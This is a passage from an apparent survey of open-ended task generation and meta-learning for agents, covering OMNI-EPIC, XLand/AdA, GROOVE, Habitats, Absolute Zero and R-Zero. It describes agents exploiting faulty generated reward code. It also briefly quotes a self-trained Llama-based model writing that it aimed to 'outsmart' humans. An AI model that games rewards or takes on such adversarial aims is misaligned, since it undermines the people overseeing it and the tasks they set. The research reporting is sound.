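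In a simulated kitchen, the task space was infinite, so the model (GPT-4) had to propose the tasks and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. A single agent again trained on the growing list. It learned 13 tasks to a success rate of 60%, compared with 2 when learning progress guided the choice among randomly generated tasks and none with random tasks alone. But the random tasks could require up to ten steps, whereas GPT-4 proposed tasks such as picking up a knife. The count therefore reflects how easy the proposed tasks were as well as how much the agent learned.

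### Writing the environment as code

OMNI could choose goals only within environments that already existed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had the model write the environment as well. Their system adds tasks to an archive in a loop:

1. It picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the five most similar tasks that agents have learned and the five most similar ones they failed.
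2. A language model reads these and describes a new task in words.
3. The same model translates the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the scene and defines the reward, the end of an episode and a separate test of success. If it crashes, the model sees the error message and gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. Another language model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting.
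5. A simulated robot, which can drive, turn and jump, trains on the task for two million steps.
6. The success test decides whether the robot has learned the task. If it hasn't, the model can revise the environment once. The task then enters the archive as a success or a failure.

Each task has its own agent, as in POET. Training on a new task starts with a copy of the agent from the most similar task solved so far. Faldor and colleagues compared this with training from scratch on 25 tasks, and the median share of tasks learned was 63.2% with copying and 36.8% from scratch.

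The system checks whether a task is interesting after proposing it, because the proposer receives only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to how researchers get an idea from a few earlier works and then search the literature to see whether it is new.

In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both. A robot that had already learned to cross the moving segments learned to cross the new bridge. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. In that run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. In comparison runs that left out part of the system, the robots learned only 7 tasks when the proposer didn't see failures, 5 when it saw randomly chosen examples, and none when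 its instructions didn't ask for learnable tasks. However, Faldor and colleagues show only one run of each variant.

They also ran the loop for 200 rounds without training, assuming robots would learn every task. The tasks spread from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms. The full system covered more kinds of task than versions without the archive or the judgement of which tasks are interesting, as measured by a separate model that places similar texts close together.

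To measure progress in the runs with training, Faldor and colleagues modified ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new challenges, so that a task counts only if a language model also rates it as interesting. OMNI-EPIC's count kept rising throughout the runs and was significantly higher than that of the reduced versions. But this is a weak test of whether the tasks are interesting, because OMNI-EPIC's tasks had already passed a similar check and the extra condition excluded none of them.

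In the only human evaluation, fifty participants watched videos of robots attempting tasks, read the task descriptions and judged whether the robots had succeeded. They agreed with the automatic test 72.7% of the time. They were not asked whether the tasks were interesting, although the system is supposed to imitate human judgments of interest.

### One agent for one large game

OMNI-EPIC produces a collection of specialist agents, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that any of them generalises. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses generated code to train a single agent for Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. Agents there must gather resources, make tools and survive on the surface before they can explore the dungeons below.

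DiCode spends 20% of its training steps on the full game and the rest on generated levels. To make a new level, it picks an old one that the agent solves at least half the time, provided the agent mostly fails every level already derived from it. It favours candidates with high learnability. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the chosen level's description and the agent's success rates on that level and in the full game, then describes a new level and writes code for it. The code can change the starting equipment, the surroundings, the strength of enemies and the goal, but not the game engine.

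In one case, the agent could make iron armour in a level with workstations already built and resources close by. The model wrote a new level without this help and with more goals. The agent's average success rate on the generated levels stayed around 50% throughout training.

After two billion steps, the researchers tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds of the full game. DiCode's agents averaged a score of 48.55 over eight training runs, and the best alternative averaged 41.59. They were also better at the steps that lead deeper into the game:

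| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the second dungeon floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

The best alternative was the same agent trained only on the ordinary game. Replay and Sampling For Learnability did not beat it, probably because they could only choose among random maps, which change where the iron is but don't make the armour any easier to craft.

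The score dropped to 42.82 when the language model could set only the goal, not the starting conditions or rules. It dropped to 41.12, no better than ordinary training, when the model had no information about the agent. With a smaller version of the language model, with 30 billion weights instead of 235 billion, the score was 44.38. So the gain depends on reshaping the environment in response to the agent, and it grows with the ability of the model that writes the levels.

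A DiCode run also took longer, at 32 hours against 9 for ordinary training on the same type of graphics card, mostly because the simulator had to recompile for every batch of new levels. Both were trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show what the ordinary agent could have learned in another 23 hours.

### Choosing the next task from video

The language model in DiCode receives only success rates as information about the agent. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) adds video. It trains teams of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft, and a model that can process video picks the next battle from 12 existing maps, each with several difficulty settings, rather than writing a new one. The model chooses after seeing one recorded match, the team's win rate and a list of the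 team's earlier maps.

The video model's advantage is clearest when the win rate is uninformative. In one match, a team clearly outnumbered the enemy but then panicked and lost to the last opponent. Its win rate was 0%, so the map would have looked hopeless under a score based on success. The video model kept the team on the same map, and its win rate rose to about 80%.

A team's policies carry over from map to map through a curriculum of 16 tasks. Pantè and colleagues then took copies and trained each on one of three unseen maps for ten million steps. The table shows the average win rates over five runs:

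| Unseen map | Video and text | Text only | Random curriculum | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% |

Robust replay did no better than 4% on any of the three maps. The video made a large difference on two of them, although many of these figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points, and most of the results come from a small set of carefully chosen battles. Teams trained from scratch with settings tuned to each map still did better on two of the three, but finding those settings took about 100 times as many steps per map as the whole curriculum.

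### Cheap worlds and generated video

The systems described so far generate tasks to train an agent. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates them mainly to test how well agents learn in very different environments. It expands a theme into a detailed description and then a formal specification, from which coding agents write the program. The program keeps the rules of the world separate from what the agent can see and how the world looks, so researchers can hide information from the agent, or present the same rules in a different setting, without rewriting the rest.

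An environment costs $4.12 on average. Of 100 themes, 65 produced environments that passed the automatic checks, and Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of these for variety and suitable difficulty. Seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the maximum reward on those 36.

The learning methods used in these environments edit an agent's written instructions or program code. The underlying language model stays the same, and no other neural network is trained. One method improved scores by about 8 percentage points on six environments, but when Zhang and colleagues applied a single method to all 36, the gain was only about 3 points. Picking a suitable method for each environment worked better. So a learning method that works in one generated environment often fails in another, and meta-learning would have to solve this problem.

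Video models can generate worlds without program code. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a world from a text description and continues it frame by frame for a few minutes as a user or agent moves around. In November 2025 the company presented SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model that plays many video games and can also act in Genie 3's worlds. In SIMA 2's self-improvement process, Gemini proposes tasks and estimates how well the agent did, and the agent's recorded attempts become training data for the next version.

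Generating the environment as video removes the need for a simulator, but the video has no underlying list of objects and positions. A program can't look up whether, for example, a box has reached its goal, so another model has to judge that from the images. The generated world may also not follow consistent rules. DiCode keeps a fixed game engine for this reason, although this means its language model can't invent new mechanics.

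### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

A program can run perfectly and still define the wrong task. Three of the environments that OMNI-EPIC wrote show how this happens:

- *Push a cube into a target zone.* The robot earns 1 point for each time step it stays on the platform and 10 for getting the cube into the zone, which ends the episode. It can therefore earn more by holding the cube just outside the zone than by finishing.
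- *Push a cube into a target zone, in an open arena.* This task follows the previous one and no longer ends the episode on success. But the quantity that the code labels as the cube's distance to the zone is actually the robot's distance. The robot passes the test by driving into the zone without the cube.
- *Push a box to a wall, climb onto it and jump onto the wall.* The success test accepts any contact with the wall. The robot also earns 10 points whenever it touches the wall after losing contact, so bumping into it repeatedly pays better than climbing.

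None of these errors causes a crash, so the repair step can't catch them. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less open to exploitation than the reward, because the agent doesn't train on it. The test would have exposed a robot that stalls in the first task. But in the other two tasks, the same language model wrote both the reward and the test and made the same mistake in both. Errors like these may explain some of the cases where people disagreed with the automatic test.

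The models' instructions include hand-written rules against particular faults, such as tasks that let the robot go around obstacles or require it to pick things up. These rules cover only faults that somebody has noticed, and the models don't always follow them. During the long run that involved no training, one task asked the robot to pick up building debris and sort it into bins, and its code counted a piece as picked up when the robot touched it.

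AutoEnv checks its environments more thoroughly. A simple agent first plays each environment to find crashes, and a validator written for that environment checks that its goals are reachable. Then a weaker and a stronger language model play it. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, the rewards are probably close to random, and AutoEnv discards the environment. This comparison would not necessarily catch the errors above, because a stronger agent may also be better at exploiting a faulty reward.

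DiCode avoids many of these errors by defining every goal as a combination of achievements that the game already tracks. But the game also gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and gathering resources, and the agents collected these and ignored the level's goal. As a result, the language model couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goals the agent was ignoring. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the full game.

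Another possible remedy is a learned success detector, a model that watches the agent and decides whether it has done what the description asks. It wouldn't repeat a mistake in the code, and it could judge tasks that are hard to check by program, such as tidying a room. Faldor and colleagues tried this with a model that looked at one image per second, but found it too inaccurate. Pantè and colleagues' result suggests that even a small video model can now extract useful information from an agent's behaviour, though choosing the next map requires less accuracy than deciding whether a robot has succeeded. If such a detector supplied the reward, agents could also learn to exploit its errors.

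### Familiar themes and human taste

Language models tend to generate things that resemble what they have already seen. OMNI-EPIC's instructions include hand-written example environments, including a boat that crosses lava at the press of a button and a door that opens with a lever. In the run with training, it then generated tasks such as jumping between platforms over lava and lowering a drawbridge with a button or lever. The longer run also contains clusters of similar tasks, such as fetching an object outdoors, in connected rooms or on two floors.

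The archive and the second judgement are meant to prevent repetition. They increased variety in the comparison runs but don't guarantee it, because the judge sees only the ten nearest tasks. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer could keep returning to types of task that the judge rejects, although they think this is unlikely. They found no matching environments online, but they can't rule out that the environments resemble ones in the model's training data. They expect a growing archive to lead the model beyond human examples, but they haven't tested this over long runs.

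This hope is in tension with the reason for using language models. Human text makes their proposals resemble problems that people care about, a structure that random generators lacked. It also defines what counts as interesting. OMNI-EPIC's judge can accept a task because it is novel, useful to people or fun to watch, but a good stepping stone may be none of these. POET's kneeling walker learned to stand because of a course with small stumps, which few people would have called interesting.

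In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues expected the judge to have faults. If a generator were trained to maximize the judge's ratings, Goodhart's law would apply again, and the generator would learn to produce tasks that only look interesting to the model. They proposed correcting the judge with regular human feedback, as developers do when they train chatbots on human preferences. This might keep the judge closer to human taste but would not help with useful tasks that people also find dull.

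Human text also affects agents that are language models, because they may guess the rules of a world from its wording. AutoEnv counters this in 8 of its 36 environments by reversing the usual meanings, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. An agent can do well in these environments only if it pays attention to what happens when it acts.

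## Have generated tasks produced agents that learn new tasks quickly?

Most agents in the last few sections either had to solve a new task on the first attempt or trained on it for millions of steps. Meta-learning aims for an agent that learns an unfamiliar task within a few attempts. DeepMind ran the largest experiments of this kind in XLand, a space of three-dimensional games.

### How XLand builds its games

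In the first version, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, put each task together from three parts:

- A *world* is a landscape of floors, walls and ramps. It contains movable objects in three colours and four shapes, and each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.
- A *game* gives each player a goal, such as holding a yellow sphere. Goals combine about 200 simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding and their opposites) with "and" and "or". A player earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is true.
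- The *co-players* are up to two other agents with goals of their own.

If one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to avoid being seen, the game is hide and seek. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, and goals of moderate length allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

An attempt lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives its own goal in coded form. It never observes its reward, so it has to recognise from the images whether it has succeeded.

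People designed this task space carefully. The controls and physics never change, so skills carry over from one game to another, and small changes to a game or landscape usually change its difficulty only slightly. The generator recombines existing parts but can't add a new kind of object or relation.

### Filtering tasks and chaining generations

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so XLand tests each candidate before training on it. The agent and a control that acts at random each play the task ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it rarely scores high, it usually beats the control by some margin, and the control does badly.

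Suppose a high score is 450 points, the agent must beat the control by a margin of 2 points, and the control's average must stay below 5. A game passes if the agent scores between 40 and 120 and the control scores 0. A game fails if the agent often scores 600, because the agent has mastered it, or if both score 0, because it offers no reward to learn from. These limits are similar to POET's range of acceptable scores, but they change during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents with different limits and regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

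DeepMind also trained five successive generations of agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one (*distillation*), then continued with reinforcement learning. Earlier agents also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, whenever an agent reached its goal, the goal flipped to its opposite, so the agent had to undo what it had just done. This reward encouraged agents to interact with the world, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent that can't see its score risks losing points by moving anything.

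The table shows scores on test games that the agents had not trained on. A score of 100% means that an agent did as well as the best mixture of a fixed set of comparison agents, not that it played perfectly.

| Agent | Test tasks with any reward | Score exceeded on 90% of games | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for people, for example because they required making an opponent pick something up.

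Selection mattered, since the score at the lower end of the range dropped by about 65% when Stooke and colleagues removed the filter and kept everything else the same. They did not vary the number of available games, so the experiment doesn't show how much a smaller set of games would have lowered the score.

### What the first XLand agents could do with a new game

The test games came from nearly the same procedure as the training games, so they were new combinations of familiar parts. The 42 games that people wrote by hand differed more from the training games. The agents had never trained on capture the flag but could play it. Another game placed the target on a high floor without a ramp, a layout the training generator never produces. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze it there and walked up. Stooke and colleagues note that this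 could be a search for a ramp or just a habit of moving things when the agent doesn't know what to do.

The agents failed when a game broke an assumption that had always held in training. They walked into a chasm with no way out, because training worlds never contained such a chasm. They also failed at games that required several improvised ramps, and at a game in which they had to lead a follower to a particular floor.

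All of this is zero-shot generalisation. Stooke and colleagues came closest to measuring faster learning when they trained the agent for another 100 million steps on some of the hand-made games, using ordinary reinforcement learning. It rose from 39% of the highest conceivable score to 77%. A new agent trained for the same number of steps reached only 9% and got no reward on most of the games. The experienced agent even learned to lead the follower.

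The comparison is fair, since both agents had the same experience of the new game, and the advantage is large. The 100 million steps took only half an hour on DeepMind's hardware because the simulator is so fast, but at 900 steps for every two minutes of game time, they amount to about 154 days of continuous play.

### AdA: several attempts at the same task

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) changed XLand so that an agent has to learn during the test itself. They added *production rules*. When a rule's condition is met, for example when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, those objects disappear and others may appear in their place. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to find out by experiment what each combination does.

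A program writes the tasks before training starts:

1. Draw a goal, such as holding a black cube.
2. Add a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order to produce the objects in the goal.
3. Place the objects for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten that have no use.
4. Add dead-end rules, which use up needed objects and produce useless ones.
5. Choose at random which parts of the rules to hide.

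This scheme can describe more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. For the main run, Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks.

The agent, called AdA (for "adaptive agent"), plays each task for one to six *trials* of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the first XLand agents, it observes its reward. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, as in Duan and colleagues' mazes.

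AdA's memory is a Transformer that covers about the last 1,800 time steps. A version of level replay chooses the training tasks by estimating regret from the agent's prediction errors. Bauer and colleagues use only the errors from the last trial, because the agent is still experimenting in earlier trials and large errors there don't mean that it plays badly. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, partly imitating a smaller agent for the first 4 billion. It was still improving when the run ended, so it had not yet learned all it could from this fixed space of tasks. Training both agents took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

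### How fast AdA adapted

Bauer and colleagues first tested AdA on 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator. They gave it up to 13 trials, more than the six it had in training, and compared its last-trial score with that of a copy trained on the test tasks. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. On its first trial it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't reduce its zero-shot performance.

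In one hand-made task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed for it. With one or two trials, AdA tried combinations and found either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it repeated the successful combination and took a shorter route to the objects. After eight trials, it performed nearly as well as the copy with extra training.

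This task was one of 30 that the researchers also gave to 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Because a person can't forget a task and start again, each player attempted a given task with only one number of trials (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8), which left about 19 players for each combination of task and number of trials. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the players, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA's and the players' scores with their own best results. Both still improved over a similar number of trials.

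The comparison measures how quickly AdA and people adapt to a new task, and leaves out what they learned earlier. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, about 420 years of play in this one family of games, while the people had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of other experience. Meta-learning uses long training to make later learning fast, and AdA does adapt quickly. Thirteen trials take at most 3,900 steps, about 25,000 times fewer than the fine-tuned XLand agent needed, though the tasks were different.

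Half of a separate agent's training tasks were for two cooperating players. The agent improved with more trials on almost 90% of unseen tasks, and two copies of it learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time and usually trained each version only once. Five runs of one version had differed only slightly.

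| Part | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention, Transformer | The plain recurrent network didn't adapt; attention recovered most of the gap to the Transformer |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, especially with many trials |
| Choice of tasks | Random, filtered, replay | Both kinds of selection did far better than random; replay was best, especially with many trials |
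| Number of tasks | 200 million, 25 billion | The larger pool was better, especially for large networks |
| Landscapes | One empty room, 4,000 worlds | Larger networks soon stopped helping in the empty room but went on helping in varied worlds |

Selection and a larger task space both helped. The larger pool probably helped because it contained more distinct games and worlds, which large networks memorise more easily when there are few. With 30 episodes for every accepted task, a run of 25 billion steps has time for only about a million tasks, too few to get through even the smaller pool. But that pool contains only 50,000 games and 4,000 worlds, so the same ones keep recurring in new pairings. The larger pool has ten times as many games and over twelve times as many worlds.

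The result on landscapes is less certain. The two groups of agents imitated different teachers, and Bauer and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the landscapes. Each group also took its test in its own kind of world.

Both versions of XLand select from tasks built from hand-designed parts. Stooke and colleagues evolved many of their landscapes beforehand, together with an agent learning to find an object. But while the main agents trained, neither version mutated good tasks into new ones, as POET and ACCEL do, and the range of possible tasks stayed the same. Generated tasks did produce an agent that adapts quickly, but the results are evidence for selecting tasks well from a very large designed space. Neither paper tested a generator that could extend that space.

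### Where AdA failed

People solved a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA did not. The player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues point out that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed a task with the same restriction, in which the player must turn an object into something safe to carry and change it back later.

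In its first trial on each of these two tasks, AdA watched a person's successful attempt through its own camera. On several simpler tasks, such a demonstration let AdA succeed immediately, although it had never trained with demonstrations. The demonstrations did not help on these two, and a copy of AdA with extra training also failed at them. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the two tasks are too different from the training tasks.

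A learner whose prior gives almost no weight to a kind of solution may not repeat it even after seeing it work. The bandit learner in section 6 had this problem with payouts it had never encountered. AdA had a milder form of it on two tasks that differed only in whether the agent had to fetch a black cube on the left or a yellow one on the right. It went for the black cube by default, apparently because of a bias from training, and needed several trials or a demonstration to correct this.

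AdA did handle some unexpected tasks. In one, objects vanished when lifted, so the agent had to push them instead, though almost every training task involved lifting. *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* (Brennan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) cites this task as a promising sign of learning outside the training domain. But the physics, objects and type of rule were all familiar, as in every test of AdA, and nobody tested it in a different simulator.

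AdA's exploration also has limits. AdA observes how many trials remain, and an ideal learner might use that to take more risks early on. But its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight. This may be the best policy in XLand, or it may reflect the training reward, which counted every trial and discounted later ones. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials. This limit came from the training set-up, since training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory let AdA keep improving for more than 30 minutes of play.

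### Learning the learning algorithm

AdA adapts to new tasks using only its memory, in a way that suits XLand's rules. Another approach is to meta-learn the rule that updates an agent's weights, in the hope that it works for any agent in any environment. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG, 2020) does this with a recurrent network that reads an agent's experience backwards from the end of an episode. For each step, the network outputs a target for the action probabilities and a target for a set of predictions whose meaning is also learned. The outer loop adjusts this network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

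LPG learned its rule on small grid worlds, and the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games, which look nothing like them. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how the choice of grid worlds affects this transfer. They trained rules on randomly generated sets of different sizes and tested them on simplified Atari games. The rules trained on more worlds did better overall, and significantly so on three of the four games. Because the same generator produced all the sets, this comparison separates the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their type.

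Their own method, GROOVE, then chooses the worlds. Its score, called *algorithmic regret*, adapts PAIRED's idea of a second agent:

Regret(η, φ) = V_φ(A) − V_φ(η)

V_φ(η) is the final return of an agent trained in world φ by the learned rule η, and V_φ(A) is the return of an agent trained there by a standard, hand-designed algorithm A. If the standard algorithm's agent gets a return of 0.8 in a winding maze and the learned rule's agent gets 0.3, the regret is 0.5, and the maze is worth replaying. Like PAIRED's estimate, the score is low in worlds where both agents fail, even if a better algorithm would succeed.

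Each measurement requires training two agents from start to finish, whereas ordinary replay needs a single attempt by an existing agent. Training a generator would have required many more measurements, so Jackson and colleagues kept the random generator and used replay to choose among its worlds. With a faster implementation, a full run took three hours on one graphics card.

GROOVE did better than LPG on 39 Atari games and worse on 17. Since GROOVE uses LPG's network and the same kind of grid worlds, the gain comes from how it selects training tasks. Of the selection scores that Jackson and colleagues tried, only algorithmic regret consistently improved results on unfamiliar games. GROOVE's test games also differ from its training tasks much more than XLand's do. But the learned rule did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms, and an agent that uses it has to train on each game from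 scratch, whereas AdA adapts to a new task within a few trials.

In 2025, DeepMind researchers published a much stronger rule in *Nature*, meta-learned from the experience of many agents in existing environments such as the Atari games. It outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari and several leading algorithms on benchmarks it had not been trained on, and it improved as the researchers added more environments and more varied ones. People had built these environments over many years, mostly as games or tests, so they already had the variety and structure that are hard to generate automatically. The finding supports using many varied tasks, but it also sets a high standard for generated ones.

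### Smaller, open versions

Brennan and colleagues object that DeepMind released neither version of XLand, so other researchers can't check the results or build on them. Their United Unity Universe is a free toolkit that includes a reconstruction of XLand 2.0, with six million landscapes and six million sets of rules, or 36 trillion combinations. It extends the original by allowing rules that require several conditions at once and by letting users add their own objects, actions and scenery. Researchers can therefore test an agent in worlds with different rules and graphics, a test AdA has not had, but they still have to train an agent comparable to AdA in the toolkit.

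XLand-MiniGrid, one of the domains in which Rutherford and colleagues tested learnability, uses the same kind of rules on a flat grid and needs far less computation, so other groups can repeat their experiment. As with AdA, they found that training on well-chosen tasks works better than training on random ones.

Kinetix, from 2024, generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics problems, from walking machines to simple video games. An agent trained on them solved some human-designed levels without practicing on them. Fine-tuning this agent on a chosen level worked much better than training from scratch, and it solved some levels on which training from scratch failed completely. This matches the fine-tuning result from XLand, and both studies tested their agents in the same simulator used for training.

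### Habitats: a library of self-made goals

The most recent evidence comes from *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), which builds new tasks from earlier ones throughout the run. It keeps the environment fixed and evolves reward functions written as program code. Each reward function has its own policy, and every policy is tested under every reward function. A reward function survives only if its own policy earns the highest score on it and beats random play. One language model then uses the table of results to select which survivors to alter and how, and another writes the new code.

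The main test of reuse took place in a card game with eight card values, one card in the hand, three places on the table and no built-in goal. Evolution produced goals such as putting cards in ascending order or placing two equal cards on either side of a different one. Bolouri and colleagues then froze 15 of the surviving policies and trained a new controller, which chose one of them at every step, on ten goals that they had fixed beforehand. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy from scratch on each goal for 20,000 episodes. The table shows average returns over three runs:

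| New goal | Library, 5,000 episodes | Library, 10,000 | Library, 20,000 | From scratch, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich pair | 9.93 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 6.72 |
| Target sum | 9.20 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.36 |
| High cards | 31.12 | 31.12 | 31.12 | 30.70 |
| Five other goals | 6.13 to 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Rapid clearing | 0.27 | 6.33 | 6.41 | 6.80 |
| Full house | 4.56 | 7.76 | 7.96 | 10.00 |

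With half the training, the library did better on three goals, equally well on five and worse on two. The three wins are good evidence of faster learning. The five ties are weaker evidence, because Bolouri and colleagues report the policy trained from scratch only after 20,000 episodes, and it may have reached the same score much earlier. On the full house, extra training barely helped. One likely reason is that the controller can only take actions that one of its 15 policies would take, so it can't learn a skill that the library lacks. When the language model wrote each reward without building on earlier ones, the resulting library had a return of only 0.20 out of 10 at matching three cards.

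After 10,000 episodes, the Habitats library won 62% of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The library of independent rewards won 47%, and one that altered surviving rewards without a planning step won 53%. All three used the same game and the same survival rule, so the gain came from how the system invented its rewards. The gain is modest and was measured over three runs in a game with only 6,561 states.

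The new goals were also close to the old ones. Bolouri and colleagues never showed the new goals to the system, but evolution produced near-equivalents of several, including the sandwich pair, the matching triplet and the ascending order. The controller also learns by an ordinary algorithm, so the system has acquired reusable skills but not a better way to learn.

The comparison leaves out the training needed to build the library. Each policy trained for 20,000 episodes, so the 15 in the library took at least 300,000, not counting the policies that evolution discarded. If the library saves 10,000 episodes on each new goal, it would take at least 30 goals to make up for that training, three times as many as in the test.

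## Can language models improve by training on tasks they set themselves?

In *Habitats*, language models write tasks for much smaller networks. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on problems the models write themselves. The model writes a problem as *proposer* and tries to answer it as *solver*. Reinforcement learning makes the outputs that earned a reward more likely. Unlike PowerPlay, their forerunner, these methods don't re-test old skills. They usually start from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been further trained to answer questions.

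The methods differ mainly in how they decide whether the solver's answer is right.

### Puzzles that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* trains one model in both roles on short Python programs. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out the part it can't see. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3:

- *Deduction.* The solver gets the program and the input 4, and must predict the output, 11.
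- *Abduction.* It gets the program and the output 11, and must find an input that produces it.
- *Induction.* It gets a short description and some pairs, such as 1 → 5 and 2 → 7, and must write the program. Hidden pairs test the result.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers, so grading never relies on the model's own judgment.

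The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. From then on, the proposer reads several earlier puzzles and has to write a different one. Its reward is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the solver rarely gets right, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5.

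*Absolute Zero* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, improved its average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size had trained on 57,000 curated problems and scored 48.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on programs. Some models trained on maths problems still did better at maths, scoring up to 45.8.

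Training on self-set puzzles raised the score of the general-purpose version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 39.8 to 46.8, while its developers' own instruction-trained version scores 46.7. The puzzles therefore matched conventional further training without using its data, but much of the gain may be ability that the base model already had and that other training would also have brought out.

Training the proposer contributed little. Training only the solver raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 45.4 and achieved four-fifths of the full gain. The score fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer no longer saw earlier puzzles. So showing the proposer its earlier puzzles mattered more than rewarding it for difficulty.

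Larger models gained more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. A version based on Meta's Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers conclude that this kind of training still needs human oversight, even though people no longer write the tasks.

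### Answers by majority vote

Most questions can't be settled by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used no outside checker in *R-Zero*. They made two copies of a base model, trained one to write maths questions and the other to solve them, and treated the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

Suppose the solver attempts a question ten times and answers 12 five times, 10 three times and 8 twice. The accepted answer is 12, and the agreement p̂ is 0.5. The proposer's reward is

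1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. Here the first part is 1, the maximum. If the right answer is actually 10, the solver's next training round rewards it for a mistake.

In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. This filter removes many badly worded questions, and without it the scores dropped. But it also selects questions on which the vote is uncertain. Huang and colleagues measured how often the accepted answers were right by comparing them with those of stronger models. The table combines these checks with the maths scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, including the round-by-round results from the project page for *R-Zero*:

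| Round | Average maths score | Accepted answers right, according to GPT-4o | According to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not given | 42% |

More than four-fifths of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round undid part of it. The questions became harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. As the questions got harder, the majority answer became less reliable.

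Wrong answers only partly explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first round, when about 71% of its accepted answers were right, while the model with 4 billion weights was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also make a model's output less varied and amplify its biases.

Using separate models to set and solve the tasks helped. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both, only 63% of the accepted answers were right in the first round, and the maths score fell after that. They suspect that a model is overconfident about its own questions. *Absolute Zero* also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies its answers.

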